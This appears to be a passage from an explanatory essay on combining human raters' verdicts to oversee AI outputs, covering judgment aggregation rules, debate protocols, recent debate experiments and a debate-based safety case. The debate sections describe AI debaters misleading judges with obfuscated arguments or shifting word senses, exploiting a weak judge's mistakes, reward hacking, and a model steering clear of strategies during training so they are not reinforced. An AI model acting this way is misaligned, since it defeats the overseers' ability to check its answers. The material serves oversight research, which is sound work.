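On a question of value, combining repeated answers may not correct any errors. If ten copies of a model all prefer serving more passengers to serving the isolated estates, this shows that the model has a stable preference. Ten residents might be split, and a majority vote would settle the question without showing that the minority was wrong.

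### Ought's test of judging arguments one step at a time

*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) tested this kind of evaluation on people. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that they considered at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. The expert then argued for the claim, true or not, using sub-claims and short quotations from the review. Another expert added quotations to undermine each step.

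Each judge saw a single step, without the review, and estimated how likely that step was to hold, for example how likely the main claim was if all the sub-claims were true. The judges made 2,722 such estimates in the experiment. A claim passed only if every step in its argument passed.

The main analysis covers 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. The table compares three versions: the claim alone, the claim with quotations, and the claim with sub-claims, each with its own quotations. The full version averaged about four steps.

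| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | Accepted claims that were true | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 8% | 100% | 55% |
| Claim and quotations | 36% | 82% | 65% |
| Claim, sub-claims and quotations | 42% | 91% | 69% |

The researchers chose the pass marks for these results after seeing the data, to accept as many true claims as possible while rarely accepting false ones. With other settings, the full version's accuracy ranged from 55% to 67%. Judges disagreed widely about individual steps and tended to believe what they read, even when the claim was false. The best setting for the full version compensated for this by failing a step if roughly the lowest estimate was below 23%, so a single sceptical judge had close to a veto.

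More than half of the true claims failed even at that setting, which is to be expected when arguments have many steps. If judges independently passed each sound step 81% of the time, about 43% of sound four-step arguments would pass.

Some errors came from evidence that is hard to split into short quotations. One review called a film's activists "rich kids" and "brats". Quoted alone, these words made them sound like high school students. The whole review showed that they were immature adults, but no short quotation could correct that impression. In another review, a paragraph showed that the critic admired the film, but no single sentence did. A step-by-step evaluation of whether advice is condescending might fail for the same reason, since condescension can build up over many sentences that are each harmless alone.

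Ought called the experiment exploratory. Its own employees wrote both the claims and the arguments, some judges saw more than one step of the same argument, and Ought couldn't tell from the data whether sub-claims were better than quotations alone. Ought planned to use larger trees. Evans's *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020) announced the experiment. Wei Dai, another writer on AI alignment, later commented there that the results seemed not very conclusive and that he could find no further updates.

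### Settling the whole by judging one step

Debate avoids checking the entire tree by narrowing the disagreement to one step. A proposer gives an answer and the sub-claims that support it, a challenger disputes one of them, and the proposer must then support that sub-claim with further sub-claims.

Combining the answers to sub-claims is sound only if both sides accept beforehand that the sub-claims would establish the overall answer. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* requires a connecting rule that everyone agrees on at the start and a person can easily check. The person must also be able to judge the final step correctly, and the challenger must be able to find a flaw if there is one.

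A dishonest proposer can undermine the last of these conditions. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) explains that the proposer can split an easy question into very hard sub-claims, so that the challenger can't locate the flaw even when it is clear that one exists. Researchers call this the problem of *obfuscated arguments*.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* avoids the problem by having the challenger pick a sub-claim at random, which requires no knowledge of where the flaw is. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and the proposer says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 papers don't really support it, so a random check has about a one in four chance of finding one. But if the proposer says that only 50 papers support the claim, one miscounted paper is enough to change the result, and the challenger might have to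 check all 50 to find it. The protocol makes the proposer lose for relying on such a fragile argument.

The general method works for any connecting rule. Call a set of the proposer's answers *sensitive* if changing all of them would reverse the verdict. The challenger gives each answer i a weight tᵢ, which can't be negative, so that the weights in every sensitive set add up to at least 1. Subject to that, the challenger makes the total

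ρ = t₁ + t₂ + … + t_q

as small as possible, and then disputes answer i with probability tᵢ/ρ. If the proposer's verdict is wrong, the answers that are wrong form a sensitive set, so the challenger picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. If the debate continues for d levels, the chance of reaching a mistake at the bottom is at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64, and about 190 repetitions would expose a false answer 95% of the time. A full tree with 99 sub-claims at every point would have 970,299 questions at the bottom.

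If a rule requires every sub-claim to be true, changing any one of them can reverse the verdict, so ρ equals the number of sub-claims. If an output must meet twenty criteria and fails one, checking one criterion at random finds the failure only 5% of the time, and the method takes no less work than checking everything. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* proves that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses only people's verdicts and doesn't examine how they reached them. Rules that let strengths compensate for weaknesses are often easier to check in this way, but that is a poor reason to adopt one if the overseer believes that honesty or safety should never be traded away.

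### When the disputed step is a question of weighing

In the transit example, two debaters might agree on every figure and still disagree about whether the extra passengers matter more than the isolated estates. They could divide this into a question about how much each group would benefit and another about how much those benefits matter, but someone would still have to compare the results, which is as hard as the original choice. Debate has removed the factual disputes, which is useful, but the judge's own view of the trade-off now decides the outcome. That view may also be less informed if the judge sees only this last step and doesn't know, for example, whether residents of the estates have other ways to travel.

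Adding judges to a debate can also change its result from one judge's overall verdict to a premise-based one. Suppose a challenger may dispute one claim about the care-home advice, either that it is accurate or that it respects the user's autonomy. If B is the only judge, the challenger can win by disputing autonomy. If C is the only judge, the challenger can win by disputing accuracy, and if A is the only judge, neither challenge succeeds. So when the challenger knows who the single judge is, the debate gives the same result as asking that judge for an overall verdict. But if all three judges vote on the disputed claim, either challenge fails by two votes to one and the advice stands, although two of the three would reject it overall.

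### What recent experiments found

Experiments on debate have mostly used questions with known answers. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, 507 people judged claims about unfamiliar science and technology. By design, about half of them started with a mistaken view of the general topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing from a single consultant left it at about 50%. When several people judged the same debate, weighted voting raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Among AI judges, debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that chance could explain. None of the methods tested for combining several AI judges' answers significantly improved accuracy.

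Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps AI judges check code and logic puzzles. A critic either agreed or disagreed with a stronger model's solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In three of five model pairings, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, on a scale that weights recognising right and wrong solutions equally. In the other two it made no difference. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just repeating them. A single critique provided most of the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable. The explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairings, and Elasky and colleagues leave open whether it holds for tasks that a program can't check.

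Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, dropped the requirement that the two models defend opposite sides. Their models look for the *crux* of a disagreement, the premise, inference or sub-question it depends on, and either model may change its answer. On very difficult exam questions, judges were right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after an ordinary debate. The method assumes that the models are honestly looking for the answer. It also works largely by getting them to agree, which leaves the judge little to decide. On a question of value, two models could agree on a trade-off that the people affected would reject.

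Researchers have also begun to use debate in training. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, a 2026 study by Zachary Kenton and colleagues gave the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking compared with ordinary training on AI feedback. In another 2026 study, Wells and colleagues found that training against a weaker judge improved mathematical reasoning but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge's mistakes.

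### The debate safety case and its human judges

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. In 2025 the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) sketched one based on debate. It covers a model that an AI company uses internally for AI research, and it excludes questions involving value judgments. The argument has to show that training makes the model play the debate game well, that good play leads to few wrong answers, that continued training keeps the error rate low during use, and that a few errors can't cause unacceptable harm.

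To argue that good play leads to few wrong answers, UK AISI imagines a process far too expensive to run, which develops every argument and counterargument and asks a judge about the end of every branch. Debate follows only one path through this tree. It must nevertheless give the same results as the full process, and the full process must usually be right. The sketch relies on these assumptions:

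- People have only limited systematic error when they judge the ends of branches. Random errors should wash out during training, but a shared bias would not.
- The AI models that stand in for those people also have only limited systematic error in imitating them.
- Small changes in the probabilities given to sub-claims don't change the overall answer.
- Dishonest debaters can't win with obfuscated arguments.
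- The model tries out the strategies that would earn high rewards, and doesn't avoid some of them to keep training from reinforcing them.

UK AISI expects good human input to be one of the hardest parts to get, and considers the overall argument fairly weak with current techniques. It also notes that a debater could use a term in different senses in different sub-claims. Nobody may notice this if people judge only the ends of branches. Words for values seem especially easy to misuse this way. One judge might agree that the care-home advice "respects autonomy" because it gives no orders. Another might agree that advice is acceptable if it "respects autonomy", taking the phrase to mean that the advice applies no pressure. Both answers are reasonable, but together they don't show that the care-home advice is acceptable.

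Allowing questions of value would also make it unclear what counts as error. When B finds the advice pushy and A and C don't, the disagreement may not be random error that averages out. The sketch allows the simulated judge to represent either an average of several people or a sample of them. For the care-home advice, taking the majority answer to each question would reproduce the premise-based procedure, which accepts the advice. Drawing a different person for each question would reproduce the distributed procedure, in which the verdict depends on who happens to get which question.

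## Procedures that use verdicts at both levels

Suppose an overseer asks the care-home panel about accuracy, autonomy and the advice as a whole. The premise-based procedure ignores the two votes against the advice as a whole, and the conclusion-based procedure ignores the majorities for accuracy and autonomy. Several other procedures use more of this information.

### Choosing the closest consistent answers

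A *distance-based rule* selects the consistent set of answers that disagrees least with the raters' own. The usual measure of disagreement is the *Hamming distance*, the number of questions on which two sets of answers differ. If J(φ) is 1 when the set J contains a yes to question φ and 0 when it contains a no, then

H(J, J′) = Σ |J(φ) − J′(φ)|, summed over every question φ.

The panel adopts the consistent set J with the smallest total H(J, J₁) + … + H(J, Jₙ), where J₁ to Jₙ are the raters' answers. Gabriella Pigozzi brought the idea to judgment aggregation in 2006 from computer science, where programs repair a contradictory database by replacing it with the closest consistent one. These are the distances for the care-home advice:

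| Possible findings | From A | From B | From C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and respectful, so acceptable | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Accurate but pushy, so unacceptable | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Respectful but inaccurate, so unacceptable | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Inaccurate and pushy, so unacceptable | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The rule eliminates only the description that no rater believes. The other three tie, so whoever chooses the tie-breaking rule decides whether the advice passes.

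Larger panels produce fewer exact ties. If the majority verdicts are consistent, the rule keeps them all. If an output must meet every criterion and the majorities conflict, the rule overturns the narrowest majority. In the panel of seven, three raters accept both premises, two accept only accuracy and two accept only autonomy. Each premise passes 5–2 but the output as a whole fails 4–3, so the rule overturns the 4–3 vote and accepts the output.

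The result is harder to accept when five raters each object to a different one of five criteria. Every criterion passes 4–1, but all five raters reject the output, so the rule rejects it. To stay consistent, the panel must then record that the output fails one of the criteria, even though four of the five raters think it meets that criterion. The five criteria are tied, so the votes don't determine which one to record as failed.

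Hartmann, Pigozzi and Sprenger (2009), in *Reliable Methods of Judgment Aggregation*, give the overall verdict an adjustable weight t, while each sub-question has a weight of 1. If aⱼ of the n raters accept criterion j and c accept the whole, the panel accepts the output when

(2aⱼ − n) + t(2c − n) > 0 for every criterion j.

The first term is the margin in favour of the criterion, and 2c − n is the margin in favour of the whole. The second margin is negative when most raters reject the whole. The rule is the premise-based procedure when t = 0 and the ordinary Hamming rule when t = 1, and it becomes the conclusion-based procedure as t grows. The care-home advice passes if t is below 1, and the panel of seven accepts its output if t is below 3.

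At t = 1, the condition is that, for each criterion, more raters accept the whole than deny that criterion. With two criteria, this test always gives the same verdict as Alabert and Farré's path-by-path rule if ties count as rejections. Eleven raters who are each right 70% of the time on each of two criteria accept 60% of good outputs under this test, compared with 85% under the premise-based procedure and 47% under the conclusion-based one. They catch 98% of outputs with a single fault, compared with 93% and 99% respectively.

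In very large panels, the Hamming rule accepts good outputs almost every time if raters are right more than 61.8% of the time on each of two criteria. The threshold is 50% for the premise-based procedure and 71% for the conclusion-based one. Hartmann and colleagues therefore recommend giving the overall verdict little weight, except in small panels of barely competent raters. Their advice held for eleven raters with 70% accuracy even when a wrong acceptance was treated as twice as bad as a wrong rejection.

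### Counting the size of each majority

The premise-based procedure treats a 2–1 vote and a 3–0 vote alike. Rabinowicz and Bovens (2004), in *Voting Procedures for Complex Collective Decision*, consider a "sophisticated" version that is sensitive to the size of the majority for each premise. One way to build such a rule is to calculate how likely each premise is to be true, using the assumptions of the jury theorem. If a share q of outputs meet a criterion and each rater is right with probability p, the odds that this output meets it are

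q/(1 − q) × (p/(1 − p))ᵐ

where m is the number of yes votes minus the number of no votes. The overseer converts the odds for each criterion to a probability, multiplies the probabilities, and accepts the output if the result is high enough.

If raters are right 70% of the time and q is 50%, this gives the 49% chance calculated earlier that the care-home advice is acceptable, so the panel narrowly rejects it. If one of the two votes had been unanimous, the advice would have been 93% likely to meet that criterion and 65% likely to be acceptable overall. If 80% of outputs met each criterion, the advice would be 82% likely to be acceptable even with two 2–1 votes.

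The rule can reject an output that both basic procedures accept. Suppose two raters approve the advice on both criteria and the third objects on both. Each criterion again passes by 2–1, so the calculation again gives 49% and the rule rejects the advice. If raters derive their overall verdicts from their answers to the sub-questions, the two overall votes to accept don't change this result, because such verdicts add no evidence in this model.

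Under the same assumptions, a 51–50 vote is no stronger evidence than one rater's opinion, because the other 100 votes cancel out. Real raters share mistakes, so a large margin is weaker evidence than the formula implies.

The overseer has to estimate both p and q. Hartmann and colleagues compared the distance-based rules with an ideal decision-maker who knew both values, and the premise-based procedure performed nearly as well as this ideal for eleven raters with q at 70%. When the decision-maker had to guess p, underestimating it led to much worse decisions, while overestimating it did little harm because the calculation then follows the majority on each premise.

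A question of value may have no p to estimate. If there is none, a 5–2 vote that advice is respectful shows how many raters would endorse that description, and an overseer who wants broad support has to choose the required majority on grounds other than p.

### Settling questions in order

Under a *sequential rule*, the panel considers the questions one at a time. If its earlier answers already settle a question, it adopts the answer they imply; otherwise it votes. The result is always consistent and raters only need to answer yes or no, but someone has to choose the order of the questions.

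In the care-home case, the majority verdict on whichever question comes last is overridden, so the advice passes if acceptability comes last and fails if accuracy or autonomy does. An overseer could defend starting with the questions that raters judge most reliably, or with those on which the panel has already published a position.

The votes can also determine the order. Slavkovik includes a *ranked agenda rule* among the main methods of judgment aggregation. It adopts majority verdicts from the largest majority to the smallest, skipping any that contradict those already adopted. For an output that must meet every criterion, this overturns the narrowest majority, as the Hamming rule does. All three votes on the care-home advice are 2–1, so the order again depends on a tie-break.

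The two rules can differ when an output only has to meet most of its criteria. In the earlier example of this kind, the output passes each of three criteria by 3–2 but fails overall by 3–2. It passes under the Hamming rule, because a consistent pass requires overturning only the overall vote, while a consistent fail requires overturning two of the votes on criteria. Under the ranked agenda rule, all four majorities are the same size, and the output fails if the overall vote comes first.

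Bovens and Rabinowicz point out that when sub-questions have sub-questions of their own, the premise-based procedure can give different results depending on which level the panel votes on. Suppose advice must be both well supported and practical. It is well supported if it cites official figures or a named expert, and practical if it lists costs or next steps. One rater is satisfied only with the figures and the costs, another only with the expert and the next steps, and a third with nothing. A panel that votes on the four details rejects the advice, because each fails by 2–1. A panel that votes on "well supported" and "practical" accepts it, because each passes by 2–1.

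### Pooling probabilities

Raters can also report how likely they think each claim is. Suppose the care-home raters give these probabilities, and each treats accuracy and respect for autonomy as independent, so that the last column is the product of the other two:

| | Accurate | Respects autonomy | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 80% | 80% | 64% |
| Rater B | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Rater C | 20% | 80% | 16% |
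| Average | 60% | 60% | 32% |
| Geometric pool | 61% | 61% | 38% |

The averages don't contradict each other, because two claims can each be 60% likely while the chance that both are true is only 32%. The conflict returns if the overseer turns every figure above 50% into a yes and every other figure into a no.

Combining the averages for the parts still usually gives a different answer from averaging the raters' probabilities for the whole. If the average is 60% for each of two sub-questions, for example, multiplying the averages gives 36%, whatever the average for the whole is. As with averaged yes-or-no answers, the gap is a covariance. When every rater treats the sub-questions as independent, the gap disappears only if the raters' probabilities for the sub-questions are uncorrelated across the panel, for example because every rater gives the same probability of accuracy.

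*Geometric pooling* multiplies probabilities instead of adding them. For each complete description s of the advice, such as "accurate but pushy", the panel's probability is

P(s) = [P₁(s) × … × Pₙ(s)]^(1/n) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. If every rater treats the sub-questions as independent, so does the pooled result, and the parts and the whole agree exactly: 61.35% of 61.35% is 37.6%. The overseer has to pool complete descriptions for this to work. Pooling only the raters' probabilities that the advice is acceptable gives 29%.

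One drawback is that a single rater who gives a description a probability of zero rules it out for the whole panel. Raters who see the criteria as connected also need many more probabilities to state their views fully. They need 31 for five criteria and over a million for twenty, whereas a rater who treats the criteria as independent needs only one for each.

A probability can also be hard to interpret on a value-laden question. When B gives the advice a 20% chance of respecting autonomy, B may be unsure how the advice would affect the user, or sure of the effect but unsure whether it counts as disrespect. B may also mean that the advice is 20% respectful, which is not a probability. An overseer should tell raters which of these to report before combining their numbers.

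### The cost of computing a verdict

*Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* shows that a computer can quickly compute the result of a majority vote on every question, or of the premise-based procedure if the premises are the basic claims from which everything else follows. The distance-based rule is much harder in general. Computing its result is complete for the class Θ₂ᵖ, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer could solve quickly with a limited number of calls to a solver for NP problems. Each call would answer a question such as "is there a consistent set with a total distance of at most 50?", so the computer could find the smallest distance by repeatedly halving the range.

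Overseers rarely need to worry about this for an ordinary rubric. Twenty independent yes-or-no criteria have 1,048,576 possible sets of answers, and a computer can check them all. If the output must meet every criterion, it is enough to compare the margin on each criterion with the margin on the whole. For complicated rules, *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* translates the problem into an *integer program*, a standard form for which good software exists. The program needs only the number of yes votes on each question. For the care-home advice it minimises

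|3x − 2| + |3y − 2| + |3z − 1|

where x, y and z are 1 or 0 for accurate, respectful and acceptable. The connecting rule becomes the constraints z ≤ x, z ≤ y and x + y ≤ z + 1.

A sequential rule has to check at each step whether the earlier answers settle the next question. The check is easy for an "all criteria" rubric but can be hard when many questions depend on each other in complicated ways. In most evaluations, the raters' time will cost far more than the computation.

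### Flagging conflicts for review

All these rules settle conflicts automatically, so the developer may never learn of them. Suppose all three raters see the version of the care-home advice that meets both criteria but suggests deceiving the parent, and all reject it overall. The Hamming rule then produces a tie between three wrong outcomes: accepting the advice, calling it inaccurate and calling it pushy.

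An overseer could instead use the conflict to decide which outputs need a closer look:

1. Each rater answers the sub-questions and gives an overall verdict, without seeing the others' answers.
2. A program checks whether each overall verdict follows from that rater's own answers. A mismatch may mean that the rater was inconsistent or that the rubric is incomplete, so the rater explains it in a sentence.
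3. The program calculates the premise-based and conclusion-based results. If they agree and there is no mismatch, the panel issues the verdict.
4. Otherwise a reviewer sees all the answers and looks for a fact to check, an ambiguous criterion or a disagreement about values. The reviewer records the decision and the reason for it, so that similar cases get the same treatment.

List's model of how often majorities conflict gives a rough estimate of the workload. His figures imply that, with two criteria, a panel of three would flag 9–22% of outputs and a panel of eleven would flag 22–62%, depending on how the raters' views are distributed. Halo effects would make conflicts rarer. Mismatches within a single rater's answers would add to the workload, but how much they add varies greatly between judges.

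It is also possible to estimate how useful the flags would be. Suppose three raters are each right 70% of the time on each of two criteria, their errors are independent, and 80% of outputs meet each criterion. Out of 1,000 outputs:

| The output is | Outputs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Good on both counts | 640 | 83 |
| Good on one count | 320 | 18 |
| Bad on both counts | 40 | 1 |

The 102 reviews would take 17 hours at ten minutes each. Without the reviews, the premise-based procedure would accept all 102 outputs, 19 of them wrongly, and the conclusion-based procedure would reject them all, 83 wrongly. Perfect reviews would therefore raise overall accuracy from 70% to 72% for a premise-based panel and from 63% to 72% for a conclusion-based one.

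The panel would still be wrong about 284 outputs on which the two procedures agree. Most of these are good outputs that fail under both procedures because two or more raters made the same mistake. Agreement between the procedures is so poor as evidence of a correct verdict that an overseer should also review a random sample of unflagged outputs. Flagging every output with a split vote on either criterion would catch more mistakes, but with these raters it would send 86% of outputs to review.

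### What discussion can repair

A reviewer may ask the panel to discuss a flagged output. With three raters, the majority verdicts become consistent if any one rater changes their mind about either sub-question and adjusts their overall verdict to match. Two of the six possible changes lead the panel to accept the care-home advice (B decides that it isn't pushy, or C decides that the cost figure is right), and the other four lead it to reject the advice.

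The end of a conflict is therefore weak evidence that the discussion went well. C might drop a correct objection because the others seemed confident, and the panel would look just as consistent as if someone had checked the figure. Keeping the original answers lets an overseer see who changed their mind and ask why.

Discussion is most useful when someone has missed a fact or misread a criterion. If B thought "respects autonomy" ruled out any recommendation and A thought it ruled out only pressure, they may agree about the advice and need only a clearer criterion. But B may understand both the criterion and the advice and still think that a firm recommendation shows too little respect for someone making a painful family decision. More discussion might persuade B, but if it doesn't, the panel is left with a disagreement that doesn't come from an error. Someone with the authority to set the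 policy then has to choose, or the developer can let users decide how direct the advice should be.

### When new information arrives

Suppose someone checks the cost figure that worried C and finds it is correct. C now accepts the advice, while A and B don't change their minds. The vote on the advice as a whole moves from 2–1 against to 2–1 in favour. But a majority of the panel already believed the advice was accurate, so the check reversed the panel's overall verdict by confirming something the panel had already accepted.

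Dietrich and List (2024), in *Dynamically rational judgment aggregation*, ask when a panel can avoid this. They call a procedure *dynamically rational* if it makes no difference whether the raters revise their views before the panel combines them or the panel revises its combined view afterwards. Writing J|p for the set J revised after learning p, the requirement is

F(J₁|p, …, Jₙ|p) = F(J₁, …, Jₙ)|p.

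They assume that anyone who learns something accepts it, changes nothing if they already believed it, and never goes from a complete and consistent set of views to one that isn't. If the questions include a minimally inconsistent set of three or more claims, as in the care-home example, no procedure can then be dynamically rational and also meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every profile of consistent views.
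- It doesn't always give the same result.
- Extra support for a claim never turns the panel against it.
- It treats every proposition separately and in the same way (systematicity).
- It is not an oligarchy.

The theorem doesn't require the panel's verdicts to be consistent, so tolerating contradictions wouldn't help.

The theorem doesn't rule out premise-based procedures, because they violate systematicity. They are dynamically rational if the panel and the raters also revise their views premise by premise and derive the rest, learning the same thing twice has no further effect, and the panel adopts any unanimous answer to a premise. With a yes-or-no premise, new information then either leaves everyone's answer unchanged or gives everyone the same answer, so the result is the same whether the vote comes before or after the information. In the care-home case, the premise-based procedure accepts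 the advice both before and after the check. Under somewhat stronger assumptions about revision, Dietrich and List prove that premise-based procedures are the only dynamically rational ones that decide each premise separately, derive conclusions from the premises alone, and never abandon a complete set of answers because another rater adopts it.

A panel that revises only its premises may be unable to take account of new information about the conclusion. If a regulator rules the care-home advice unacceptable without giving reasons, a panel that still judges the advice accurate and respectful must keep concluding that it is acceptable until it finds a premise to change. Dietrich and List leave open how serious this problem is, and whether some other reasonable procedure that gives up only systematicity would work. The Hamming rule can fail in the care-home case. If the tie-break had selected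 "accurate but pushy", the panel would have learned nothing new from the check, yet applying the rule again to the revised answers would lead it to accept the advice.

Pooled probabilities can have the same problem. In the earlier example, learning that the advice is accurate leaves each rater's probability that it respects autonomy unchanged, so the average stays at 60%. If the overseer instead pools the probabilities first and then updates them, the result is 32/60, or 53%. Dietrich and List note that geometric pooling avoids this discrepancy. Here it gives 61% in either order.

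A panel could also combine its judgments only once, either before any new information arrives or after all of it has. If it votes first and ignores its members' later changes of mind, its verdict soon stops reflecting what they think. If it waits, it has no position in the meantime, and new information may never stop arriving for an AI system in daily use. Whoever schedules the vote can also influence the verdict. When the panel votes on the advice as a whole, a developer who expects the cost figure to pass the check can get the advice approved by scheduling the vote for the day after the check, and an opponent can get it rejected by scheduling the vote for the day before.
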